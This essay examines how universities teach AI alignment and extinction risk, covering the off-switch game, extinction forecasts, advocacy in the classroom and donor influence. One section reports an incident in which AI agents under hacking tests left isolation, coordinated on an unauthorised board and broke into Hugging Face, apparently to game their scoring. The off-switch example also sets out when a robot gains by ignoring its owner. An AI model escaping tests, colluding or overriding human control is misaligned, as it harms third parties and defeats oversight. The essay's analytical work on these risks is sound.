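A proof's conclusion is certain if its assumptions hold, so disagreement is usually about whether those assumptions describe a real AI system. *The Off-Switch Game*, a paper in Stanford's course on superintelligence, makes a good exercise because a simple version needs only school arithmetic.

Suppose a household robot can take an action that its owner has a 60% chance of valuing at +10 and a 40% chance of valuing at −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. The robot can also wait and let the owner decide. If she always allows the good action and blocks the bad one, waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, so a robot designed to satisfy her preferences should let her keep control of the switch.

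Students can then change the assumptions. If the owner makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*. When *e* is above 0.4, waiting is worth less than 2, so the robot does better by ignoring her. A robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing by waiting, even if she never makes a mistake.

The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but it doesn't establish whether a chatbot has goals, or is uncertain about them in the way the robot is. Transformer lists the idea that AIs will be "rational agents" among the unsubstantiated claims that the forum LessWrong has endorsed. A good exam question would therefore give students the proof and ask what they would have to observe in a real model before applying it.

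### Forecasts and scenarios

Forecasts of extinction have the weakest support. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) found no scientific way to calculate the odds, and the published guesses range from near zero to near certainty. The guesses also refer to different events.

| Forecaster | Estimate | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom" from AI | None given |
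| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | AI kills everyone | None given |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | "Doom" from AI | None given |
| Toby Ord, philosopher, 2020 | 1 in 6 | Existential catastrophe from any cause | 100 years |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | Catastrophic outcome | None given |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | 10–20% | "Doom" from AI | None given |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic researcher | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years |

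Hinton himself says that anybody who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess". Cremer and Kemp make a similar criticism of Ord's figure. They doubt that the survey of machine learning researchers Ord relied on for AI is useful for this purpose, and they think that putting a number on a personal judgement makes it look scientific.

People who quote these figures often change their meaning. Cremer and Kemp found that the media repeatedly reported Ord's one in six as the chance of extinction, though it includes disasters that leave survivors. Broad and Metz similarly ask how likely a pandemic is to wipe out most human life, and answer with Ord's estimate of one in 30 for an existential catastrophe. Students could trace a few of these numbers to their sources and find out what each person was asked to predict.

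Students can also practise forecasting whether something will happen soon, such as a new model passing a certain test by December. One common scoring method squares the gap between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who said 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. After 20 or 30 questions, overconfident students will usually notice their mistake.

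Comparing forecasts with outcomes doesn't work for extinction. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of extinction within ten years and another gives 1%. Nobody would be left to compare the forecasts if humanity went extinct. If humanity survived, the first forecaster would have given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99%. The result would favour the second by only 1.1 to 1, which is weak evidence about who was right, even after a ten-year wait.

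Scenarios are easier to examine because they have separate steps, some of which experts can check. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts and illustrates ways AI could kill all or almost all humans, and describes them as possibilities, not inevitable events. A RAND researcher wrote in Scientific American that a few hundred megatons of certain very strong greenhouse gases would make the Earth too hot for people. Students who know some chemistry can test that number, but they can't calculate whether an AI could get the gases made without anyone stopping it. The researcher thought that each of the extinction scenarios he studied would be immensely difficult to carry out.

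*The potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (Benthall, 2026) points out that the necessary facts often come from outside AI research. Whether an AI could design a virus that dangerous is partly a question for biologists, who would have to establish that such a virus is possible. Scenarios involving nuclear war likewise depend on knowledge from outside the field. The epidemiologist and the scholar of nuclear war who teach Stanford's extinction class are therefore better placed to assess some AI scenarios than a team of computer scientists teaching an alignment class.

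### Moral arguments about the future

No experiment can show how much the lives of people who don't yet exist should count, and philosophers disagree about it. The best-known case for giving priority to extinction risk comes from consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their results. In one survey cited by Cremer and Kemp, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism.

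The case depends on enormous numbers. Bostrom considers a future with 10⁵⁴ people. Even if that future has only a 1% chance of being possible, a tiny cut in the risk of extinction is worth more, in expected lives, than saving a billion people today. Cremer and Kemp compare this with Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger claims to be a wizard and promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for a wallet. He is almost certainly lying, but if the promised reward is big enough, handing over the wallet still has the higher expected value.

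Students can examine this argument by deciding which step to reject. Some may refuse to count people who might never be born. Others may accept the value of future lives but ignore probabilities below a certain level, and would then have to explain where to set it. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whom Cremer and Kemp discuss, thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering it could cause, not because it would prevent future births.

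The same arithmetic can distort policy discussions. As Homeland Security News Wire notes, almost any sacrifice seems tolerable when weighed against human extinction. Teachers should therefore discuss how likely a disaster is before they discuss how bad it would be.

### What the Hugging Face breach changed

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Between 11 and 13 July, some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

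METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, also investigated. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored.

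Researchers had warned about reward hacking for years and had seen it in simulations. After July they had a case in which agents left a test, cooperated without permission and attacked a real company. By autumn, a lecturer could teach these dangers as observed events rather than hypotheses.

The breach also counts against some confident reassurances. In 2023, Edwards ruled out an AI takeover, arguing that there would be "too many humans in the loop" for another 20 or 30 years. One break-in is very far from a takeover, but hundreds of agents attacked a company before humans stopped them. Broad and Metz wrote in September that companies can simply shut off AI systems that go rogue. But a company has to identify a rogue system before it can shut it off, and OpenAI needed a week after the attack ended to identify its own agents as the likely culprits.

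The breach doesn't show that the agents wanted to harm anyone, cared about their own survival or could have resisted a determined attempt to stop them. It also doesn't show that an AI could kill people on a large scale. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon with a doctorate in microbiology, told CNN that making a deadly virus depends on getting the sequence, temperature and order of each step right. He added that designs for chemical weapons are on the internet, but laws and controls on materials keep the weapons rare. A RAND report described by Gulf News found that safeguards in command systems currently prevent AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons, but that this could change if militaries gave AI a part in the decision.

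A numerical example can help a class decide how much the breach should change their minds. Suppose a student had thought there was a 20% chance that agents would ever do something like this, and a 1% chance that they would go on to cause extinction if they did. Her overall estimate was 0.2%. Now that the first step has happened, it rises fivefold to 1%, but that 1% is as much a guess as it was before July. A student who had been sure that agents would break out of a test should hardly change his estimate.

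Experts who know about the recent incidents still disagree about the risk of extinction. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* describes an *MIT Technology Review* analysis in which one contributor saw no realistic way for AI to kill everyone with its present abilities, while another was more cautious.

### Other subjects teach open questions too

Supporters reply that universities have always taught unsettled questions. Physicists teach dark matter without knowing what it is, and historians argue about the causes of the First World War though they can't test them by experiment. But measurements of galaxies rule out many theories of dark matter, and archives rule out many explanations of the war. For the comparison to hold, alignment teachers also need evidence that rules out some theories in their field.

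Researchers can check claims in much of this subject. A failed replication can refute a claim about a model, and a counterexample can refute a supposed proof. The probability of extinction is harder to check, because no available evidence shows whether a forecast of 1% is more accurate than one of 10%. It would be a mistake for a course to spend the semester refining the number, though it could reasonably spend a week on why such forecasts are so hard to test.

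Khlaaf's objection also applies to sceptics. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Broad and Metz that "we are very far away" from an AI that escapes and kills millions. His statement is also a forecast based on expert judgement. Khlaaf's side can answer that whoever makes an extraordinary claim has to prove it. That is a good rule for publishing a result, but a question is worth studying if it matters and students can learn to tell better arguments about it from worse ones.

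### How much of the reading has passed peer review?

Supporters also say that more alignment research now goes through peer review than in the years when forums dominated. This is plausible, since computer science departments have taken up the subject and their staff need publications. Reading lists are a good place to check. A sample of six well-known readings from the technical courses gives a mixed answer:

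| Reading | Where students meet it | How it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences | Utah, Princeton, Harvard | Peer-reviewed conference, 2017 |
| InstructGPT | Utah, Princeton, Harvard | Peer-reviewed conference, 2022 |
| *The Off-Switch Game* | Stanford | Peer-reviewed conference, 2017 |
| Emergent misalignment | Harvard's homework | Peer-reviewed conference, 2025 |
| Overview of catastrophic AI risks | Utah | Preprint, 2023 |
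| "Don't Fear the Terminator" | Princeton | Magazine essay, 2019 |

The four papers that passed peer review contain experiments or proofs. The two about catastrophe, one warning of it and the other arguing against the fear, did not pass peer review. So the reply holds for the technical work in this sample but not for either side of the extinction debate.

The sample probably overstates the share of the field's work that is peer-reviewed, because it consists of some of the field's most famous works. A complete list from a single course would include more preprints, company reports and forum posts. The categories also overlap, since the InstructGPT paper is both peer-reviewed and company research, written by OpenAI's researchers. The reviewers who approved its methods did not repeat its experiments.

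Teachers could label each reading on the syllabus as a peer-reviewed paper, preprint, company report or forum post, and note whether anyone outside the original team has repeated the result. Some of Harvard's students complained that parts of their course were speculative. With these labels, they could have identified those parts before the first class.

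## When does teaching about extinction become advocacy?

Advocacy is teaching that aims to win students over to a conclusion, a cause or a career. Academics have argued for more than a century about how much of it belongs in a classroom. Nearly all of them think it is wrong to make students adopt one side of a disputed question, but they disagree about whether a teacher may say which side she is on. Under the more permissive standard, a lecturer can tell her class that AI will probably kill everyone, as long as students can argue back without losing marks.

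### May a teacher take sides?

In *Science as a Vocation*, a 1917 lecture to students, the German sociologist Max Weber argued that teachers should keep their politics out of the lecture room, because students had to attend for the sake of their careers and nobody present could contradict the professor. He thought professors who wanted to campaign should do so in the press or at public meetings, where opponents could answer.

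Weber thought a useful teacher's main task was to make students face "inconvenient" facts, meaning facts that are awkward for their own side. A student who expects AI to kill everyone should learn how hard it is to make a deadly virus in a laboratory. One who finds the fear absurd should study the July 2026 breach, in which OpenAI's agents left a test and attacked Hugging Face. Weber also distrusted lecturers who claim to let the facts speak for themselves, which he called the most unfair way of putting over a political position.

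Weber's rule depends on separating facts from values. Whether an AI agent can copy itself to another computer is a question of fact, but whether people should give up some medical progress to make AI safer is a question of values. A lecturer following the rule could explain the possible benefits and drawbacks of a pause in AI development, but couldn't urge students to support one. Weber's worry about silent students still applies, because the professor gives the marks, but it applies less to a modern seminar. Most of the students who answered Harvard's survey, for example, felt comfortable speaking up.

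American professors took a more relaxed view of teachers sharing their opinions. The *1915 Declaration of Principles on Academic Freedom and Academic Tenure* of the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) says a teacher need not hide his opinion "under a mountain of equivocal verbiage", but must present other investigators' views fairly and introduce students to the best published versions of them.

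The committee asked teachers to take extra care in the first two years of college not to press their own opinions on students before they have had a fair chance to examine others. This advice applies to Stanford's extinction class, which is for first-year students, many of whom can't yet tell a standard result from a professor's hunch. Its teachers, Paul Edwards and Stephen Luby, disagree about how dangerous AI is, so students can hear an objection from somebody with as much authority as the person making the claim.

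By 2007 some American politicians wanted laws to enforce "balance" in teaching. In response, the AAUP's *Freedom in the Classroom* (2007) defined indoctrination as insisting that students accept a professionally disputed claim without letting them challenge it. By that definition, an economist may tell his class that he thinks markets are the best way for poor countries to grow, and a computer scientist may tell hers that she expects AI to cause extinction. Assigning a book isn't indoctrination either, since teachers don't necessarily endorse every book they assign, just as libraries don't endorse every book they buy.

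The AAUP lets each discipline decide what is disputed. The Washington Examiner's *No Ideologue Left Behind* objected that this replaces scholarly standards with whatever a discipline accepts. The AAUP answered a similar complaint by saying that academic freedom would end if somebody outside the profession could rule on what is true.

The objection has some force in alignment because many people enter the field already believing the danger is real. They can consider a claim settled even when security engineers or biologists reject it. A teacher should therefore treat a claim as disputed if specialists in any relevant field have professional grounds for doubting it.

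Stanley Fish, a literary scholar and former dean, wants a stricter rule. In *Advocacy and Teaching* (2007), he discusses Emily Brooker, a social work student at Missouri State University. According to her complaint, her professor required the class to sign a letter to the state legislature supporting adoption by gay couples. She refused on religious grounds, and a committee later questioned her about her fitness for social work. After she sued, the university paid her $9,000, waived $12,000 in fees and removed the professor from the classroom. The AAUP noted that other students said objectors could do a different assignment, and that no hearing had established the facts.

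Brooker's lawyers treated this as a case about religious freedom. Fish thought the professor had wronged every student, including those who agreed with the letter, because a class should study a dispute, not take sides in it. Two students with opposite beliefs can hand in the same paper if the task is to describe the dispute accurately.

Making students sign a petition for an AI pause would break both Fish's rule and the AAUP's, but asking them to analyse it would break neither. The two rules conflict over assignments such as the policy recommendations that students can submit in Stanford's CS120. Fish thinks a class shouldn't judge whether a policy is right for the country. Cary Nelson, then president of the AAUP, quotes this view in *Always Lobotomize*, his AAUP review of Fish's book, and replies that it would weaken debate in subjects such as history, law and medicine. Nelson has the better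 argument here, because future policymakers need practice at choosing between options. But the teacher must be willing to give a high mark to a student who recommends doing nothing about AI.

### May a university take sides?

A professor's freedom to hold an opinion doesn't extend to the university itself. The University of Chicago's *Kalven Report* (1967), written by a faculty committee under Harry Kalven, describes a university as "the home and sponsor of critics" and not a critic itself. The committee reasoned that a university can't adopt a collective position without censuring the members who disagree. Chicago can therefore offer a course called "Are We Doomed?" without taking an official position on the question.

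The committee made an exception for threats to free inquiry, which it said a university should oppose. It also accepted that, in rare cases, social values might affect how a university handles its property or the money it receives. One member, the economist George Stigler, rejected the second exception.

In *Save The World On Your Own Time*, Fish (2003) agrees that no university should take a stand on a social, political or moral issue. In his later book of the same name, quoted in *Academic Matters*, he also applies the rule to individual teachers, though he says they can be as political as they like in their free time.

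The Kalven committee wanted professors to have the fullest freedom to take part in politics as individuals, but it didn't discuss what they may do in class. That freedom includes signing an open letter about extinction outside class, but a professor who uses a lecture to collect signatures is subject to the norms of teaching.

A university that approves an alignment course endorses its quality, not its conclusions. An institute that exists to reduce existential risk is a less clear case. Hardly anyone objects to preventing extinction, or to a cancer centre, so the goal alone does little harm to the university's neutrality. That neutrality would be at risk if the institute campaigned for a particular AI law in the university's name.

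### Recruiting students

Student clubs have made the most open attempts to recruit. According to the Anchorage Daily News, Gabriel Mukobi announced Stanford's alignment club with a drawing of a tree. The soil represented a broad group of students, and the roots represented the most promising of them, whom the club would "funnel" up through the trunk. To protect its reputation, the club would also avoid approaching "unaligned AI professors".

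A club may recruit for a cause, as student political parties do. People know what they are joining and can leave without losing anything. But Mukobi's club also ran a seminar for credit, and students who enrolled had not necessarily agreed to be recruited into a movement. In his email advertising the seminar, Mukobi contrasted "an amazing world free from diseases, poverty, and suffering" with human extinction. He did not mention effective altruism or longtermism, although he had joined the university's effective altruism club before he started his own.

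The plan to avoid sceptical professors is more troubling than the funnel. Students are unlikely to meet the best opposing arguments if the organisers stay away from the people who make them. But the plan concerned outreach, so the club could still put those professors' papers on its reading list. The newspaper's account also contains no evidence that the organisers judged students by their beliefs.

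The Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative's *Introducing the Existential Risks Introductory Course (ERIC)* (2022) describes an eight-week discussion programme that apparently carried no university credit. The organisers wanted to introduce the field "without being explicitly associated with any particular philosophy". They also hoped to reach different people by not branding the course as effective altruism.

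A commenter objected that, apart from just under half of week 7, the content was almost entirely effective altruist or longtermist, and asked whether the organisers wanted to give an even-handed introduction or to recruit. One organiser replied that ideological independence "wasn't really what we went for". Another agreed that they should have made this clearer and could have used less writing by Toby Ord and Nick Bostrom. The original announcement had asked readers to suggest other perspectives.

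The reading list supports the commenter. In the first week, participants had 100 minutes of reading from Ord's book *The Precipice* and five minutes from Cremer and Kemp's critique of the field. Extracts from Ord's book, or notes on it, were core reading in five of the eight weeks. The core readings on AI, none of them by a sceptic, were a chapter by Bostrom, an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and an article by DeepMind's safety team on systems that exploit loopholes in their instructions. In the last week, participants discussed how to apply existential risk reduction or longtermism to their own lives and careers.

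A programme like this does little harm if people know what it is. The AAUP's 1915 committee took the same view of colleges that donors had founded to spread a doctrine. It expressed no opinion on whether they should exist, but said they should not "sail under false colors". The Cambridge programme could have kept nearly all its readings and misled nobody if it had been called "An introduction to longtermism".

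### When students prefer AI ethics

In 2024 a philosophy lecturer preparing to teach an AI safety course for the fourth time listed several ways such a course can go wrong. Most had not happened in the lecturer's own classes, and some would worry any good teacher. Students may decide that disaster is inevitable, so the lecturer recommends showing them current work on alignment and regulation, and planned to add a discussion of an AI pause. Students may also be confused if the course introduces AI as a threat to humanity without any background, which a short history of the technology can provide.

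The list also includes students who suggest that AI ethics matters more than alignment. The lecturer tries to correct them by teaching that present harms are a form of misalignment and that the two subjects shouldn't be opposed. But the claim about present harms is disputed, since Roger Grosse traces most of them to what people designed AI to do. A student can understand both subjects and still care more about biased policing, so that preference doesn't show a failure to learn.

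The lecturer may argue against a student's view as strongly as the evidence allows. Under the AAUP's rule, this would be ordinary argument as long as the student can reject it. It would become advocacy if the lecturer kept raising the subject until she agreed, or planned the course so that only one ranking looked reasonable.

The lecturer also didn't want the course to become just another grade on a transcript, and suggested pointing students to further reading, other courses, careers or activism. Careers advice is normal, especially in computer science. A fair list of careers would include jobs in AI ethics and at companies that build AI, so that students unconvinced by the case for alignment would also find something useful.

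Activism needs more caution because joining a campaign usually means accepting its conclusion. Weber and Fish would keep activism out of class. The AAUP's rule allows a teacher to mention it, but a student who is waiting for a grade may find even a friendly suggestion hard to ignore. A teacher who wants to recommend a campaign can wait until grades are final, and can also tell students about groups that oppose it.

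### Courses that make room for disagreement

In Peter Henderson's seminar at Princeton, students earn credit in graded debates for attacking a paper as well as for defending it. Before each debate, audience members write down what they liked and disliked about the paper. Students also write at least four responses to readings, which Henderson grades on effort and careful thought, not on correct answers.

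Henderson's suggested papers include the DeepMind article that the Cambridge programme assigned in its AI week. The Cambridge readings were one-sided, but at Princeton two students could earn marks by finding the article's weaknesses. This supports the AAUP's point that a reading list shows little about how a teacher uses it. Henderson also suggested a paper by Heidy Khlaaf, who has since criticised claims about extinction as unscientific.

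The debates are a limited safeguard. Students take part in only two, and the published rules don't require anyone to argue both for and against. The debates are also about research papers, not whether extinction is likely, so a student could become very good at spotting a missing experiment without ever questioning why the field considers it important.

Stanford's CS120 used a different method in autumn 2024. In the syllabus, the teachers warned students that white men in rich countries had written much of the recent work on existential risk, especially on longtermism. They said they had deliberately chosen work by a broader range of scholars, and asked students to consider how authors' social, economic and political positions affect their views.

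The note about authors' backgrounds is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that students will hear opposing arguments, because background doesn't determine what an author believes. Authors from ten countries could all expect the same catastrophe. Knowing an author's background can help a student guess what the author overlooked, but the student still has to find the mistake. The note may also have come from another course, because it refers students to a "Professor Barrett", who isn't the lecturer on the schedule, and none of the listed classes is about existential risk.

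### False balance and agreed goals

Supporters of these courses can reply that giving both sides equal time is sometimes misleading, and the AAUP makes a similar point. No sensible principle of balance would require a class on constitutional democracy to spend equal time on Nazism. Professional standards may require a biologist with a personal theory that no retrovirus causes AIDS to present the dominant view, but they don't require a biologist who holds the dominant view to spend half the lecture on that theory.

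A course doesn't need to give both sides equal time when the evidence clearly favours one. A lecturer doesn't need to find somebody who denies that AI systems exploit loopholes, since researchers have observed it many times. An extinction course would mislead students if it gave asteroids as much time as engineered pandemics for the sake of fairness.

The reply doesn't work for the probability that AI will kill everyone, because experts have no dominant view on it. A teacher can create a false balance here too, by staging a debate between someone who puts it at 99.99% and someone who puts it at zero. Many students will settle on a number in the middle, although nobody has given them a reason to.

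Another reply is that some respected subjects openly teach towards a goal. Medical lecturers want their students to cure people, and public health lecturers want theirs to prevent disease. Weber accepted that a scholar may argue for particular means if the end is already fixed. He noted that doctors take it for granted that they should preserve life and reduce suffering, and don't ask whether a life is worth living. He thought even this assumption was open to question, and gave the example of a dying patient who begs to die.

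Nearly everyone wants to prevent extinction, so a course can adopt that goal without much controversy. The teacher can then mark students down for a proposal that wouldn't work. But people who share the goal can still disagree about how big the danger is and how much people should give up to reduce it.

Public health teachers face the same difficulty. A student who thinks a vaccine doesn't work, when good trials show that it does, has made an error. If she accepts the evidence but opposes compulsory vaccination because she values liberty more, she hasn't made a medical mistake and shouldn't lose marks. Likewise, an alignment student should lose marks for misreading an experiment but not for opposing an AI pause.

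### One lesson taught in two ways

The following hypothetical lesson covers whether loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, could cause human extinction. Both versions of the lesson include the chapter "The Superintelligent Will", in which Bostrom argues that AI systems with very different goals would have similar reasons to protect themselves and gather resources.

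| | Advocacy version | Ordinary version |
|---|---|---|
| Other readings | Christiano's essay "What Failure Looks Like"; the DeepMind article on loopholes | "Don't Fear the Terminator", which argues against the fear; METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach |
| Teacher's opinion | Opens the class, as a settled fact | Comes at the end, if at all, as an opinion students can dispute |
| Essay question | "Why is loss of control the greatest threat to humanity, and what will you do about it?" | "Could loss of control cause human extinction? Which step in the argument is weakest, and what evidence would change your mind?" |
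| Marking criteria | Explains the urgency, 40%; answers sceptics, 30%; gives a career or campaign plan, 30% | States the argument accurately, 30%; gives the best case against the student's own conclusion, 30%; uses evidence well, 25%; says what would change the student's mind, 15% |

The readings in the advocacy version would be acceptable with a different question, because a class could criticise all three. The main problem is that the question assumes its answer, and the marking criteria then penalise disagreement. A student who thinks loss of control is unlikely can get a good mark only by defending a view she rejects and planning a career she considers pointless.

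A teacher who treats extinction risk as an ordinary academic subject first divides the argument into three steps: an AI system pursues a goal that nobody intended, people fail to stop it, and it finds a way to kill everyone. The class then looks for evidence for each step. The breach is good evidence for the first and some evidence for the second, since OpenAI was slow to identify its own agents as the likely attackers. It provides very little evidence for the third.

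One student might put the chance of extinction at 20% and argue that companies would notice a rogue system too late. She could add that a series of successful emergency shutdowns would lower her estimate. Another might put it below 0.1%, because a system would still need laboratories, materials and human help to make a weapon. He might change his mind if an AI system ran a difficult biology experiment without human help. Both could get full marks. A third student who wrote only that AI is terrifying, or that the fear is science fiction, would do badly.

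A department can check whether the marking is fair. Two members of staff write essays of similar quality that reach opposite conclusions about extinction risk, and the course's usual markers grade them among the students' work without knowing which essays the staff wrote. One pair proves little, because markers often differ by a few points. If the essay with the more alarming conclusion scored higher in nine pairs out of ten, the department would have good reason to think that the markers were rewarding belief in the risk.

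## Do donors and AI companies shape what is taught?

Donors have helped decide which courses exist and what students can do after them, but there is little evidence that they have told professors what to teach. AI companies are more visible in the classroom, where their employees give guest lectures and one employee teaches Harvard's course. Either kind of tie can affect a course without anyone giving an order, because professors know who might fund the next course and whom they can easily invite to speak.

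### What donors have paid for

The largest grants funded activities around the courses. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Global Catastrophic Risk Education* lists $250,000 to Stanford in December 2019 for student research and a speaker series. Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative — Global Catastrophic Risk Education* lists another $1.5 million in January 2021 for student fellowships, research, career development, speakers and "faculty support" over two years. A later gift of $630,000, listed in Open Philanthropy's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative General Support*, brought the total to $2.38 million. Paul Edwards and Stephen Luby had taught their extinction class before the first of these grants, so the money expanded existing work.

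A separate scheme paid academics to develop courses on alignment, pandemics, other global catastrophes, effective altruism or longtermism. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) said the usual grant for a mid-career academic was $30,000–50,000. The money could cover a summer salary, release from other teaching, graduate assistants, or up to $10,000 for guest speakers.

Of the 17 entries on the scheme's list of past grantees, eight are for courses on effective altruism or longtermism, and only four clearly cover alignment or interpretability. The alignment and safety courses at Princeton, Toronto and Harvard are not on the list, so this scheme does not explain most of the recent growth in such courses in computer science departments.

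Individual grants were small. Open Philanthropy gave $31,773 in August 2023 for Daniel Brown's course at Utah (*University of Utah — Course on Human-AI Alignment*), and he had a separate $140,000 for research. It also gave $58,141 for an Illinois course that covers alignment, and Good Ventures lists $27,555 for a Princeton undergraduate seminar on longtermism and existential risk. The journalist Michael Specter got $110,000 from Open Philanthropy in September 2022 to teach two courses at MIT (*Michael Specter — Existential Risk Courses at MIT*). Open Philanthropy made two more philosophy grants, of $33,000 (*University of Southern California Course Development Support*) and $15,524 (*University of Washington — Philosophy of AI Course Development*).

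Those six course grants total about $276,000. In 2025 the foundation gave $380,800 to one summer research fellowship for students at Chicago, according to Longterm Wiki's *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)*.

A student running a club could be paid more in a year than a professor got for developing a course. Open Philanthropy's *University Organizer Fellowship* reports total funding of about $6.8 million for 2022–2024, spread over more than 100 places, though some of it supported effective altruism and rationality clubs. In 2023 the Anchorage Daily News reported that an undergraduate leader could receive up to $80,000 a year, plus $14,500 for health insurance and up to $100,000 for the group's expenses.

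### Which schemes have ended

Most of the schemes that paid students and teachers directly have closed or changed hands:

| Scheme | What it offered | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Course development grants | Usually $30,000–50,000 for an academic | Closed "for the foreseeable future" |
| Century Fellowship | Two years of support early in a career | Closed to applications since September 2023 |
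| Pay for undergraduate organisers | Up to $80,000 a year, as reported in 2023 | Ended on 1 January 2025 |
| Expenses for AI safety clubs | Commonly $2,000–10,000 a year under Open Philanthropy | Taken over by Kairos in 2025 |
| Grants for training, events and careers | No fixed amount | Open |

In *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding*, Rose (2024) announced that Open Philanthropy would stop paying student organisers. He amended the post in January 2025 to keep stipends for graduate students but not undergraduates, explaining that paying graduate students was "less unconventional" and that their time usually had more valuable alternative uses. Open Philanthropy's reference rates for graduates in the United States were then $25–32 an hour. The two-year scheme described in Coefficient Giving's *The Century Fellowship* had already stopped taking applicants.

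Kairos promised in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* to fund clubs at about the same level as before. It gives each group $500 to start and pays later expenses through a card with a spending limit, so organisers no longer receive that money in their own bank accounts.

Some money for new courses is still available. In 2026 a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving invited academics and graduate students to express interest in running a version of Harvard's seminar, and said the foundation might help with administrative costs. The offer was informal and named no amount. It could still have a large effect, because it would spread a single course, with its readings and assignments, whereas the old scheme asked professors to design their own.

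### How a grant could affect a course

Money most obviously affects which courses exist, because a grant for one subject gives a professor a reason to teach it instead of another. However, the foundation also listed courses it would have liked to fund but had not, including Stanford's extinction class and the Berkeley course by Stuart Russell and Andrew Critch. Professors evidently teach these subjects without a course grant. According to an older copy of the page, from Open Philanthropy, some of those teachers worked for organisations it supported in other ways, including Russell's research centre and the Stanford initiative, so they were not independent of the funder.

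The foundation had some influence over readings because applicants had to submit a one-page outline and a short list of possible texts, and it could choose the proposals it liked. It said it would be excited to fund critical approaches, and it let teachers depart from the outline if they kept to the agreed topic. Afterwards, grantees had to submit the syllabus, enrolment figures, student evaluations and a half-page account of the teaching. A professor hoping for a second grant, like the one Specter received, would have had a reason to please the foundation even if it never commented on the content.

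Brown's course is good evidence against close control by donors. The foundation asked for alignment courses that discussed the risks, "especially potential existential risks", and he spent one of 28 classes on existential risk. But this is only one course, and a philosophy seminar on longtermism would be a harder test. The best evidence would come from checking whether funded seminars include fewer critics in their assigned readings than unfunded seminars on the same subject.

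Student clubs depend more on ready-made readings than professors do, because a student with no training in the field is unlikely to replace large parts of a curriculum. The Anchorage Daily News reported that student leaders could use a curriculum called AI Safety Fundamentals, which an OpenAI employee had developed and a donor-sponsored organisation provided.

Donors can also pay for speakers' travel. Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Safety Seminar* records a $6,500 grant for experts to travel to a seminar led by Dorsa Sadigh, whose 2018 course consisted mainly of guest talks. A small grant can matter a lot in a course like that. But the grant description does not give the foundation the right to choose speakers, and the money may just have let Sadigh invite people who lived further away.

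There is less evidence about hiring. The published terms of the course grants gave the foundation no part in appointments, and most grantees already had academic posts. The Stanford grant's "faculty support" is vaguer, which matters because a donor who pays for a new post has much more influence than one who pays for a summer's work.

Donors' effect on careers is the best documented, because they say openly that they want it. Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* lists "increasing the number of careers devoted to these problems" among its aims. A student who becomes interested in extinction risk during a course may find a paid summer fellowship available, while these schemes offer no such help to a classmate who concludes that the risk is exaggerated. Even a balanced course could therefore send more graduates into the field than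 its arguments alone would.

### Barak's two employers

Boaz Barak teaches at Harvard and works on OpenAI's alignment team. He raised the "potential conflict of interest" himself in *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, and said he was trying to include a range of speakers so that students would hear more than OpenAI's view.

He also acknowledged that this remedy was limited, because OpenAI's staff were easier for him to recruit and he knew more about the company's methods. Barak taught a class on one of these, the model spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave. Groups of students wrote their own specs in the class. He thought the discussion might inform future changes to OpenAI's spec, so the company could learn from the course as well as influence it.

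In September 2025 Barak listed seven confirmed speakers from outside OpenAI. Three worked at Anthropic, one at Google DeepMind, and one each at the non-profits METR, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. This exposes students to OpenAI's competitors and to people who investigate its models, but the range is still narrow, since none of the seven came from an AI ethics group or was there mainly as a critic of the field.

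A speaker from a non-profit may also be tied to a donor. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. OpenAI still chose Redwood to help investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and the grant is no reason to doubt Redwood's findings. But if a course invites one speaker from OpenAI and another from Redwood, the speakers' organizations are, between them, tied to the two main sources of money in the field.

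Barak said he would find out from his students how well he had handled the conflict. Harvard's survey was mostly reassuring, except that one student complained that the course was too uncritical of industry research.

Others worry that a company employee who teaches such a course will be too mild about what the companies are doing. One commenter on the Harvard course noted that OpenAI wants to develop AI capable of recursive self-improvement. The commenter considered this extremely dangerous and feared such courses would focus on short-term harms that embarrass companies. Another replied that a tie to OpenAI was acceptable if the teacher told students that many reasonable people find the companies' conduct highly irresponsible.

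The schedule gives the first commenter only limited support. Barak taught a class on recursive self-improvement in 2025, and Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2026) names it in two of this autumn's 13 sessions. But session titles don't show whether students are free to conclude that OpenAI should stop pursuing it, which is what matters here. A lecturer could spend three hours on making the process safer without asking whether anyone should attempt it.

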